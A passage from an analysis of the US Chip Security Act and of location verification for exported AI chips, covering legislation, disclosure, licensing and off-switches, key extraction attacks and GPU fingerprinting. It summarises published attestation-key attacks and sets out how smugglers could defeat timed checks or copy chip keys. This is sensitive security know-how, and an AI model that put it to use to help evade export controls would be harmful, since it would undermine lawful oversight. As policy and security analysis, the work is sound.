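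### The committee vote and the defence bill

On 20 March 2026, a few days before the House committee took up the bill, Cotton and Huizenga wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Citing the charges against people associated with Super Micro, they asked him to start on some of the bill's anti-diversion provisions immediately (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March, by 42–0 according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill had benefited from the Trump administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. That assistance did not amount to an endorsement, which the White House had still not given in November.

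The sponsors then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. The House passed its version without comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In the Senate, the Chip Security Act went into the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators managing the bill. Rocco welcomed this in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that had endorsed the Act. By November, The Korea Times was describing the Act as part of the Senate version, in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

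In early December 2026, House and Senate leaders approved adding the Act to the final defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Eastland cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, who also said that the bill had changed very little. Congress had not yet voted on the final text, and negotiators had not published it, so nobody outside the talks could check which deadlines and exemptions had survived. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that vendors would still have alternatives to timed replies.

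### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that the United States now has two bad choices: block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, which drives honest buyers there towards Chinese suppliers, or sell freely and accept that some chips will reach China. CAIS Action Fund says that verification would let the government allow trusted buyers more chips, because it could check where the chips went. The June 2026 amendment reflects this idea by requiring Commerce to report any recommendations for relaxing export rules on chips with the mechanisms. It would not oblige Commerce to relax anything, so buyers would bear the burden of the checks before knowing whether they would benefit.

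Supporters of the Chip Security Act also argue that BIS is too small to inspect enough data centres to keep up with smuggling. *Action Alert* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, cites a Financial Times investigation that found more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

Supporters point out that Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. This shows that a large operator can do it routinely, but Google has no reason to deceive itself, so its example doesn't show that the check would work against a dishonest owner.

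Trade associations had asked for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it was required. CAIS Action Fund calls this a trap, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. The point is fair, but a vendor could run a trial on a few thousand chips in several countries and invite outside teams to try to fool the system. This would test the main uncertainties without a worldwide mandate.

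Some data centres have no outside connection, so their chips cannot respond to pings. Opponents said that such sites could not comply. The audit and certification options largely resolve that objection, although inspections cost far more per chip.

Supporters are less convincing on privacy. CAIS Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering, and the government would get no live feed. But every version of the bill lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip, including its location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. Commerce might never use this power on a large scale, but a foreign buyer would be right to assume that it could.

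### The H20 and Nvidia's statement

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to meet US limits. The regulator's statement cited calls by American lawmakers to put tracking functions in exported chips, but gave no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

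The regulator may have wanted to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, so its questions are weak evidence about the H20 itself. They are better evidence of how such a bill affects trust. The bill was less than three months old and far from becoming law, but it had already given a foreign government a public reason to question an American product. Nvidia could deny the accusation but could not easily disprove it, because a buyer cannot read the firmware inside the chip.

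Nvidia answered in August with a statement headed "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that no secret backdoor is a good one, because any hidden way into a chip is a weakness that somebody else can find. The argument is strong when applied to remote control, because a chip carries out any command with a valid signature, whether the sender is the vendor, a government or a thief who has stolen the signing key. Since all chips of one model share the same design, a single stolen key or flaw could put hospitals, banks and research laboratories at risk at the same time.

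A timed reply is much less dangerous, because no command in the exchange can stop the chip or read its memory. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's remark that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors" and argues that a location check would be such a feature. That is technically true if the owner runs the software and can stop it. But if the law required the check, an owner who stopped it might face an investigation or lose access to future chips, so the owner's control would be limited.

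### New vulnerabilities and untested technology

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made a more detailed security case against the original 2025 bill. It argued that because vendors sell the same chips at home and abroad, attackers who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where American military and government chips are, or use the mechanism as an entry point to disrupt them. Old chips could keep the flaw for years after vendors had fixed newer ones.

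Later changes to the bill answer part of this. They removed the study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips and any prospect of the bill requiring extra components. The exemption for chips inside the United States only partly helps. If a vendor ships one version of its firmware worldwide, the code for answering landmarks will be in American data centres too, even if nobody uses it. To fix this, the vendor would have to leave the code out of domestic chips or let owners switch it off.

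Any new code that handles outside messages can contain mistakes, and how much harm they can do depends on what the code can reach. A small routine in the GPU's security processor that accepts a fixed-length nonce and returns a signature gives an attacker few ways to exploit it. But the routine runs close to the device identity key, so a mistake there could do more harm than one in an ordinary monitoring program.

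The center compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. Each encrypted message included a field that let officials recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep officials out. The device checked the field with a value only 16 bits long, so a user could try tens of thousands of false fields until one passed, then encrypt messages that officials could not read. The center incorrectly says that the flaw let unauthorised people in.

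CAIS Action Fund rightly stresses that Clipper exposed the contents of private messages, which a timed reply does not. It also defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, but the comparison with Clipper weakens this defense, because disclosure alone did not earn trust. The government had announced Clipper publicly, yet people distrusted it because the encryption method was classified and the government could obtain the keys.

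The center also doubts that the checks would catch smugglers. It says that delay measurements are imprecise, and that knowing a server is in Singapore doesn't show whether it belongs to Google or to a shell company that trains models for a Chinese customer. The second problem affects every way of checking location, including a visit by an inspector who sees only racks of servers.

The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". "Untested" is a fair description of timed replies from GPUs, since accounts of the H100 prototype give so few details. "Infeasible" is harder to defend, because the bill accepts audits. Industry executives also expect mandatory tracking to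 deter foreign buyers, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Trade groups say this would give part of the world market to Chinese competitors.

### What Nvidia is said to have told Foster

Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been more positive in private, saying in technical discussions that of course they could do what the bill would require. Infobae's Spanish-language report on the interview adds that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment and has not confirmed the account.

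Foster's account is one sponsor's recollection of a private conversation, and he has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. It also does not establish which method Nvidia meant. A company could comply through audits while still believing that timed replies were unreliable. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", which supports Foster's account but does not address accuracy or cheating. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies abroad to use its own tracking software.

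### What disclosure would involve

None of the four texts requires a vendor to tell a chip's owner how the check works. Commerce must consult outside experts, including specialists in security and privacy, but its report to Congress may include a classified annex. CAIS Action Fund says that software for timed replies "would be transparent and controlled by the chip's owner". That is a good design, but a vendor could comply with the bill without using it.

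The dispute over the H20 gives a practical reason for going further, because buyers who have heard both the accusation and the denial need a way to check for themselves. Such a check has five engineering requirements.

The vendor would first publish the protocol, meaning the exact messages that pass between the chip and the landmark, their order and what each side does with them. An owner could then record the traffic and compare it with the published protocol. If each challenge contains a 32-byte nonce and each reply a 96-byte signature, twenty rounds carry about 2.5 kilobytes, plus a few more for certificates and connection overhead. A program that sends megabytes is also sending data that the protocol doesn't account for.

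The owner should also be able to read and compile the source code of the client, the program on the server that passes messages between the network and the GPU. If the result matches the vendor's released version byte for byte, the vendor has not added anything to the program it distributes. Owners with strict security rules could write their own client from the published protocol.

Connections should start from the owner's side. IAPS proposes that owners open their firewalls to messages from the landmarks. Security staff dislike this because other people might use the same opening. The client could instead connect outwards to each landmark and receive the challenges over that connection. This would not reduce accuracy, since the landmark still starts its clock when it sends the nonce. The owner could choose any time within a set period, for example a week. Choosing a quiet hour would give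 an honest owner a faster reply and a tighter bound on the chip's distance, but it would not make a distant chip appear closer than it is.

The fourth requirement is a complete list of the data fields that leave the site. A location check needs the chip's identity, the nonce, the signature and perhaps the firmware version. It doesn't need the telemetry that operators collect for their own purposes. Keeping that telemetry separate matters because a record of power use, for example, can reveal when a company is training a model.

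A list of fields cannot rule out every hidden message. Some signature methods include a random number, and malicious firmware could leak a few bits at a time through its choice of that number. Other methods always produce the same signature for the same message, so an owner using one of them could send the GPU the same challenge twice and treat two different answers as a warning.

The last requirement is independent review, because the owner can inspect the client but not the encrypted firmware inside the GPU. Outside experts would examine the firmware's source code, try to break it, and publish their findings along with the hash of the version they examined. The GPU's attestation report already contains firmware hashes, so the owner could confirm that the chip is running the reviewed version. This would link the hash to an audit, which the Trusted Computing Group says is necessary.

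The owner would still have to trust that the hardware reports its measurements accurately. A Chinese regulator might reject any reviewer chosen by an American company or the US government, so buyers would need the right to appoint their own. Even full disclosure would not persuade someone who objects to the US government knowing where the chips are.

### Hidden trackers in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of chips, placing them in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

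These trackers have their own batteries, so they can report their position on the road from a port to a warehouse, when the chips cannot respond to a landmark server. This can help investigators follow a suspicious shipment and find out who handles it. But the trackers work only until someone finds them, and a smuggler who suspects a tracker can open the crate and search.

Secrecy makes much less sense for a function in every exported chip than for surveillance of a particular suspect. With hundreds of thousands of chips in the hands of customers, universities and foreign governments, somebody would eventually notice the traffic, and the discovery would appear to confirm the Chinese regulator's allegations. The tracker reports have probably also made open documentation more important for vendors, since buyers now know that the United States sometimes hides devices in servers.

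### Does disclosure help smugglers?

Cryptographers have a long-standing answer to the objection that a published check tells smugglers what they have to defeat. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key in minutes but may need years to replace a stolen design.

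The principle holds for most of a location check. A smuggler who knows the message format still can't sign a nonce without the chip's private key, and one who knows that replies must arrive within 5 ms still can't make a signal travel faster. The client software also wouldn't stay secret for long, because it runs on the smuggler's own server, where he can reverse-engineer it. Although Clipper's encryption method was classified, Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a working device.

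The principle does not fully cover location checks, because they also rely on assumptions about networks. In the earlier example, a chip in Kaliningrad with a private fibre line could meet the 2 ms limit of a landmark in Gdansk. Publishing that limit lets a smuggler work out that the line would meet it before he pays for the lease, when he would otherwise have to guess.

The smuggler could also find the limit by experiment. He would buy one chip legally, install it in Gdansk and delay its replies a little more each week until it failed the location check. Each failure would leave a record, so secrecy has some value, because it slows a covert adversary and raises his risk of discovery. The tighter 1 ms limit is safer because it works even if the smuggler knows it.

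Where a limit can't be that tight, the verifier can publish the list of landmarks but choose from it at random for each check. The random choice works somewhat like a key. A smuggler who has the list still doesn't know which landmarks will time the chip next, so he needs a fast route to all of them.

Investigators can also keep their methods secret when the behavior of the chip and its software is public. Tax authorities, for example, publish their forms without revealing which returns they will audit. A verifier could likewise document every message a chip sends but keep secret which patterns of delay trigger an on-site inspection. If those rules leak, they are easy to change, unlike firmware in chips that have already left the factory.

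## What should happen when a check fails

Under one of the three design rules, a failed location check should lead to questions, and the chip should keep running. The main reason is that chips that are where they should be will often fail the check.

### Innocent failures

A timed check succeeds only if the chip, its server, the data centre's network, the internet route and the landmark are all working at once. A technician may have switched off the server to replace a fan, or a new firewall rule may block the connection to the landmarks. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips and networking equipment in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to swap them periodically. At any time, some chips on a verifier's list will probably be waiting for repair.

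A check can also fail for reasons outside the owner's control, such as a detour in the internet route. An attacker can flood the landmarks with traffic so they can't time anyone's replies, although IAPS notes that most such attacks last only hours.

If the owner of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen unplugs the network cable, the chip stops responding, just as it would with any of these faults. A single failed check is therefore weak evidence of which has happened.

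### Three results and a graded response

A missing reply and a quick reply from the wrong country are both failures, but the second is much stronger evidence. A verifier can keep them apart by recording one of three results:

| Result | What the verifier has seen | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A valid signature that arrived within the time limit | None needed |
| Not confirmed | No reply, or one that arrived too late | Outage, rerouting, firewall, maintenance, repair |
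| Inconsistent | Evidence against the registered location, such as a 2 ms reply to a landmark in Seoul from a chip registered in Singapore | Unreported resale, repair abroad, faulty landmark clock |

After a confirmed result, the verifier only has to schedule the next check. An occasional random inspection would still be useful, because a private fibre line might have skewed the landmarks' measurements.

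If a check does not confirm the chip's location, the verifier should first retry over hours or days and check the network path, as in the IAPS design. If the failures continue, the verifier asks the owner to repair the connection or produce a maintenance record within a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. If the owner doesn't respond or the response is unconvincing, an inspector visits. The inspector can plug a laptop into the server and have the chip sign a nonce on the spot, without using the internet. If the chip is missing or the owner refuses entry, the vendor stops selling to that owner.

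O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country when its reply is too slow to rule that out. This assumption is a sensible reason to demand better evidence, but a penalty based on it would punish owners for delays caused by their internet provider's indirect routing.

An inconsistent result justifies moving faster. The verifier should immediately repeat the test with other landmarks, in case one of the original landmarks has a faulty clock, and contact the owner the same day. The vendor could hold pending deliveries until an inspector has visited. Measures that affect the chip itself should come only after an inspection or a refusal to allow one, and the owner should be able to appeal.

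Nvidia has already tried inspecting sites and withholding shipments in its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities are investigating over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had visited a Malaysian data centre in connection with Megaspeed. Nvidia suspended shipments after learning that it could not open certain boxes at one site.

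A refusal to sell has to bind server makers and distributors as well as the chip vendor, since chips often reach their users through those companies. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a block list by the summer of 2025, but shipping records show that more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips reached the company over about the next eight months, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, which carries a New York Times investigation. The investigation also found that Nvidia sometimes ignored its own list.

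### How many alarms would be false?

The figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 chips every week and compliant chips fail 0.1% of their checks. That would produce about 100 false alarms a week, or 5,200 a year. A small enforcement agency could not investigate them all.

Retrying makes false alarms rare if each failure is independent of the last. The chance of three failures in a row is then 0.1% × 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a billion. With 5.2 million opportunities a year, a false alarm would occur about once every 190 years.

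Real failures often share a cause. Suppose a damaged undersea cable forces an internet provider to send its traffic through a more distant city for a month. The detour adds 10 ms to every round trip, which adds 1,000 km to the distance bound at fibre speed. If 2,000 of the chips use that provider, all of them may fail their checks three weeks in a row, and the three-failure rule would then produce 2,000 false alarms. Retrying an hour later would help even less, because the cable would still be broken.

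The verifier can look for innocent causes by grouping failures by provider, landmark and site. If data centres with different owners fail together, a network fault is the likely cause. If one site fails while its neighbours pass, a network fault is less likely, though a local power cut or a new firewall rule could still be responsible. The verifier should not dismiss a failure just because many chips share it, since a smuggler who emptied a data centre would also make all its chips fail at once.

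Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when diversion is rare. Suppose now that 1% of the 100,000 chips have been diverted, and that after retries the verifier flags 90% of the diverted chips and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 diverted chips and 990 of the 99,000 honest ones. Just under half of the alarms are true. The proportion depends heavily on the assumptions:

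| Chips diverted | Honest chips flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

A 48% hit rate is excellent for investigators, because nearly half of their phone calls or visits would find a diverted chip. But if each alarm automatically disabled a chip, the system would shut down more legitimate chips than smuggled ones. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that even rare false alerts could interfere with training in a cluster of thousands of chips. At a failure rate of 0.1% per weekly check, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose ten a week, and each loss could interrupt a job that needs all the chips to work together.

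### The case for enforcement by the chip

Supporters of stronger measures reply that reporting a failed check does not stop anyone from using a chip that is already in China. By the time an inspector finds an empty rack in Malaysia, a buyer in Shenzhen may have been training models for months, and US officials cannot collect the hardware. A chip that would not work without permission would be worth far less to a smuggler.

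One way to build this is an operating licence, a signed file that lets a particular chip do a limited amount of work. It is separate from the export licence that a government issues for the sale. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that vendors could deliver as a firmware update:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence that carries its own identifier, a valid signature from the regulator and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
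2. If it finds one, it permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, the basic step of the chip's operation.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence. If there is none, it halts until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can email the chip's identifier to the regulator and load the licence by hand. If an inspection found chips missing, the regulator would stop issuing licences for them.

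Expiry matters because the owner controls everything that reaches the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an owner could block a command to stop, so the only reliable way to shut a chip down remotely is to give it a licence that expires unless renewed. An owner who blocks messages would also block the renewals the chip needs to keep running.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Storage could be a problem because the safest place to record used licences is in fuses, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and 100 were free, weekly licences would use them all in less than two years. Making them last five years would require licences of at least 18 days. Switching off the chip also ends the current licence, so frequent restarts would use up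 the fuses faster.

A firmware lock would also be open to physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through the chip's circuits, so an attacker would have far more to disable. But such chips would take years to design, and replacing the chips already in use would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, calls enforcement built into hardware largely theoretical.

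Licensing has commercial precedents. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some chip functions. Petrie argues that licensing might let vendors sell chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

### Slower chips and region locks

A chip without a valid licence could slow down instead of stopping. O'Gara and colleagues describe limits on the whole chip or on a single function, such as memory transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses limits on the bandwidth between chips. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so slow connections would make the chips much less useful for training one, though each chip could still run smaller jobs.

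US officials have considered a related restriction. A draft rule that Reuters saw in March 2026 would have exempted some installations of fewer than 1,000 chips from licensing if the seller monitored them and the buyer used software that prevented the chips from forming a cluster (The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*). O'Gara and colleagues warn that owners could get around bandwidth limits by routing data through the server's main processor, though this would be slower, and that better methods of training across separate clusters could make the limits less effective.

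A region lock would make the chip work only in permitted countries. The chip would have difficulty determining its own location, because it can't rely on satellite signals and only the landmark gets the result of a timed check. The landmark could send the chip a signed permission after a successful check, but if that permission expires, the region lock is an operating licence that depends on location.

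Representative Bill Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with each chip's licence verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Infobae contrasts this with the Chip Security Act, which would locate diverted chips without disabling them. Neither account specifies what the chip would be connecting to, how long a licence would last or whether a chip could store spare licences. Those details would determine how the system behaved during an outage.

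### The case against

Opponents worry most about stopping the wrong chips. If a hospital runs its diagnostic software on GPUs that need a licence, a failed renewal could take the software offline during treatment. An allied government's military or emergency services could face the same problem. These cases are hypothetical, but by the arithmetic above, errors would probably be common if a failed location check were enough to block a renewal. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) adds that a complete shutdown would disrupt unrelated work on the same system. Slowing the chip would reduce the harm, but for a hospital that needs an answer in seconds, it might be almost as bad as a shutdown.

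3DTested reports that Nvidia has called proposals for tracking or disabling features in hardware a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". That description fits chips designed to shut down on command, since anyone who stole the signing key could send the command. Under Petrie's design, someone who stole the regulator's key could forge licences for smuggled chips but could not cancel licences already stored on legitimate ones. To shut down legitimate chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until their spare licences ran out. That is harder than sending a stop command, but a long attack on the licensing service could affect every customer at once.

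The buyer also has to trust whoever issues the licences. A company in the Gulf might worry less about hackers than about a future US president who withholds renewals during a trade dispute. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments. Requiring all of them to sign would let any one government stop the chips, which a majority rule would prevent.

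The prospect of location tracking alone led China's internet regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors. An off-switch would give foreign buyers a stronger reason to choose another supplier.

The arguments against a shutdown are strongest when a failed timed check triggers it automatically. Even IAPS, which sees throttling as a powerful incentive to comply, would add it only after the checks had been thoroughly validated for accuracy and security. Petrie's example of withholding licences after an inspection is easier to defend, because somebody has looked for the chips and not found them. But the regulator can withhold a licence only if the chip needs one to run. To be able to stop the 1% of chips that are smuggled, it would have to make the other 99% depend on licence renewals too.

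### When the server is unreachable

A commenter on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) put the basic choice clearly. If a data centre blocks outside connections, a remote control either does nothing or disables the chip. The designs differ mainly in when they make that choice:

| Design | If the chip is already running | If the chip restarts |
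|---|---|---|
| Timed check with reports only | It keeps working, and the verifier records "not confirmed" | The same |
| Remote stop command | It keeps working, because no command arrives | The same |
| Stored operating licences | It works until the licences run out, then halts | It starts if it has an unused licence |
| Permission requested at start-up | It works until its allowance runs out | It does no work until the server returns |
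| Licence with throttling | It slows down when the licences run out | It runs slowly unless it has an unused licence |
| Region lock | It keeps working or stops, depending on the default setting | The same |

Petrie proposed that chips without secure memory for recording used licences should request permission at start-up. This arrangement is the most fragile during an outage, because a brief power cut could leave a whole data centre waiting for a server it cannot reach.

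A reserve of four weekly licences would let a hospital get through a month without contact, but it would also let a stolen chip work for a month. To limit stockpiling, Petrie would have the regulator issue new licences only after the chip proves, in an attestation report, that it has used its old ones. The regulator still can't give honest owners a longer grace period than smugglers unless it already knows which are which.

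### Chips that never answer

The most serious objection to the graceful-failure rule is that the scheme works best on owners who cooperate. If a failed check doesn't affect the chip, a smuggler can keep the chip offline and use it indefinitely.

The usual reply is that a chip's failure to respond can itself be reported, provided that a chip registry shows which chips should be responding. Each entry would need a date for the first response and a schedule for later ones. For a site with no outside connection, the registry could list inspection dates instead. An unexplained missed date would lead to the same steps as any other unconfirmed result.

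Early detection could limit later shipments, though it would not recover the chips already missing. Suppose a shell company buys 1,000 chips a month and sends them all to China. If the verifier expects a first reply within eight weeks of delivery and allows four more weeks for an explanation, the vendor can stop selling to the company after about 2,800 chips. If the first check were an annual inspection, the company could buy 12,000 chips before it took place.

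By then the shell company may have disappeared, leaving nobody to question. Belfield proposes recording a chain of custody, in which the last registered holder is responsible for a diverted chip. That would encourage distributors and server makers to examine their customers more carefully, since they could be blamed if a buyer can't be traced. He also argues that advanced chips become outdated so quickly that companies must keep buying new ones, which makes refusing future sales a real penalty. It would hurt an established cloud company, but not a shell company set up for a single purchase.

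The registry can flag only chips that fail to answer. If a smuggler could copy a chip's private key to a machine left behind in Malaysia, that machine would answer every challenge on time and the registry would never flag the missing chip.

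## 2025 and 2026: can the chip's secret be stolen, and what could replace it?

The checks described so far locate whatever machine holds the chip's private key. If someone copied the keys from 1,000 GPUs in Shenzhen, one ordinary server in Malaysia could answer the checks for all of them. More landmarks or a tighter time limit would only confirm that the server is in Malaysia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore treats protecting the private key as the main security problem for remote location checks.

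### An attacker who owns the chip

Nvidia designed the H100's key with operators such as cloud companies in mind. A cloud company has a reputation to protect, guards its buildings, and would have trouble explaining why a technician was taking GPUs to a laboratory. A smuggler, by contrast, owns the chip, can spend months trying to extract the key, and can buy spare chips to practise on, even if the attempts destroy them.

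In the August 2025 edition of Nvidia's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential computing should withstand software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to restore old software or replay old data. Their example of a basic physical attack is a device inserted into a connection, such as the one between the GPU and the server, to read the traffic. They put sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service out of scope.

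Tee and Happel name two laboratory tools beyond that line: focused ion beams, which can cut and rewire circuits at microscopic scale, and laser scanning microscopes. They argue that an owner with such tools might be able to extract the key. Nvidia's exclusion is consistent with that, but it means only that the company makes no promise, and doesn't show that anyone has extracted a key.

### What the published attacks extracted

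The best-known recent attack was on the server's main processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic between an Intel processor and its memory and recovered a key used to authenticate the server's attestation reports. The machine had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status when they did this. With the key, they could sign false reports that protections were in place. The weakness lies in how the processor encrypts its memory, and Intel has indicated that no update can change this on existing chips. On AMD servers, they recovered signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. These keys are separate from AMD's own attestation key.

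SecurityWeek correctly reported that keys taken this way could also compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. The researchers did this without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, and the forged Intel report made the combination look sound.

This matters less for location checks if the GPU signs every timed challenge, because the delay would then show how far away the borrowed GPU was. But a design would fail if it relied on the host processor to attest to the software that answers the landmark.

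*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Each firmware version has its own signing key, which the processor derives from a root secret so that old firmware can't calculate the keys of newer versions. The attack exploits outdated firmware to recover the root secret itself. Anyone who does this can forge reports for every later version, including versions that correct the flaw. The earlier toy DICE example has the same weakness, since whoever learns the first secret can calculate all the others.

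No one appears to have published an extraction of an Nvidia GPU's own identity key. The H100's design should make extraction harder than the attack on Intel, because only a small security processor inside the chip can read the key, and the GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip, where it is difficult to tap.

But few outsiders have been able to examine the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes experiments with only one open-source part, the driver's kernel module, and relies on informed guesses about components the researchers couldn't reach. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. An intelligence agency that had extracted a key would have no reason to publish the result.

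### One key or ten thousand

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of a similar set-up at around $170,000. These figures cover only equipment, and no source here gives a cost per chip for extracting a GPU's key. An attacker can reuse the equipment, but has to spend time on each server and may damage some. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that even for the best protective enclosures, the cost of defeating each additional device is difficult to estimate.

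Chuang and colleagues needed only one stolen key because the services they attacked accepted reports from any genuine Intel processor. A location verifier with a chip registry requires a reply from each registered chip, signed with that chip's own key. A smuggler therefore needs a separate stolen key for each missing GPU, or 10,000 keys to hide 10,000 GPUs.

The cost of repeating an attack matters more than the cost of the first success, as this example with invented figures shows. The laboratory method costs $500,000 to set up and $20,000 per chip, while the software method costs $2 million to develop and $10 per chip.

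| Chips | Laboratory method, average cost per chip | Software method, average cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $520,000 | $2,000,010 |
| 100 | $25,000 | $20,010 |
| 10,000 | $20,050 | $210 |

If smuggling a chip brings in an extra $15,000, the laboratory method is never profitable, however many chips the smuggler has, while the software method is very profitable at 10,000 chips. A flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors is therefore more worrying for export controls than an impressive demonstration on a single chip. Theft of the key a vendor uses to sign its firmware is also more worrying, because the thief could load firmware that misuses the identity key on every chip he owns.

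The time allowed for honest owners to fix connection problems also gives a smuggler time to steal keys. If a verifier allows two weeks for repairs, the smuggler can take the chips offline, copy their keys and have the decoy server answering the verifier before the deadline.

### Hardware fingerprints

One alternative is to recognise the chip by accidental physical differences that arise in manufacturing. Two GPUs of the same model have the same circuits, but some parts are slightly faster on one than on the other.

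Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, showed that websites could use such differences to track people. A script in the browser timed drawing tasks on different parts of the GPU, and the timings could distinguish computers with identical hardware and software. In a trial with more than 2,500 devices, adding these timings to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could follow a device by up to 67%. Nobody in the trial tried to imitate another device, as a smuggler would.

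Tee and Happel adapted the idea to location checks in 2026. Their proposal works as follows:

1. Before selling a chip, the vendor runs a fingerprinting program on it with many random numbers, called seeds, and stores the results.
2. Later, a landmark sends the chip a seed that it has not used before and starts a clock.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the resulting fingerprint.
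4. The verifier compares the fingerprint with the stored ones for that seed and checks how long the reply took.

The fresh seed does the work of a nonce, so the owner can't replay an old answer.

The program makes the GPU's processing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The first unit to reach the counter reads 0, the next reads 1, and so on. A unit that usually reaches the counter before its neighbour on one GPU may usually reach it later on another. The program repeats the race over many rounds, and the seed determines which thread (strand of the program) takes part in each unit and how long it waits before starting. The numbers that all the units read make up the fingerprint.

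To compare two fingerprints, the verifier adds up the differences between their numbers to get a distance. Suppose a stored fingerprint begins 3, 7, 2, 9. A new one that begins 3, 6, 2, 9 is at a distance of 1 and probably comes from the same chip. One that begins 5, 4, 8, 1 is at a distance of 19.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, running the program ten times on each with each of two seeds, or 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two:

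| Runs used for each check | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two | 100% | 98.5–100% |

In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, as the scheme requires.

These are good results for a first attempt, but an export-control system would be much larger. If 100,000 chips were each checked once a week, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 mistakes a week. Even the perfect score with two runs is consistent with an error rate of 1.5%. More chips also mean more chances that two will look alike, since the number of pairs rises from 276 with 24 GPUs to about 50 million with 10,000. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers of chips would require more fingerprints at both registration and verification.

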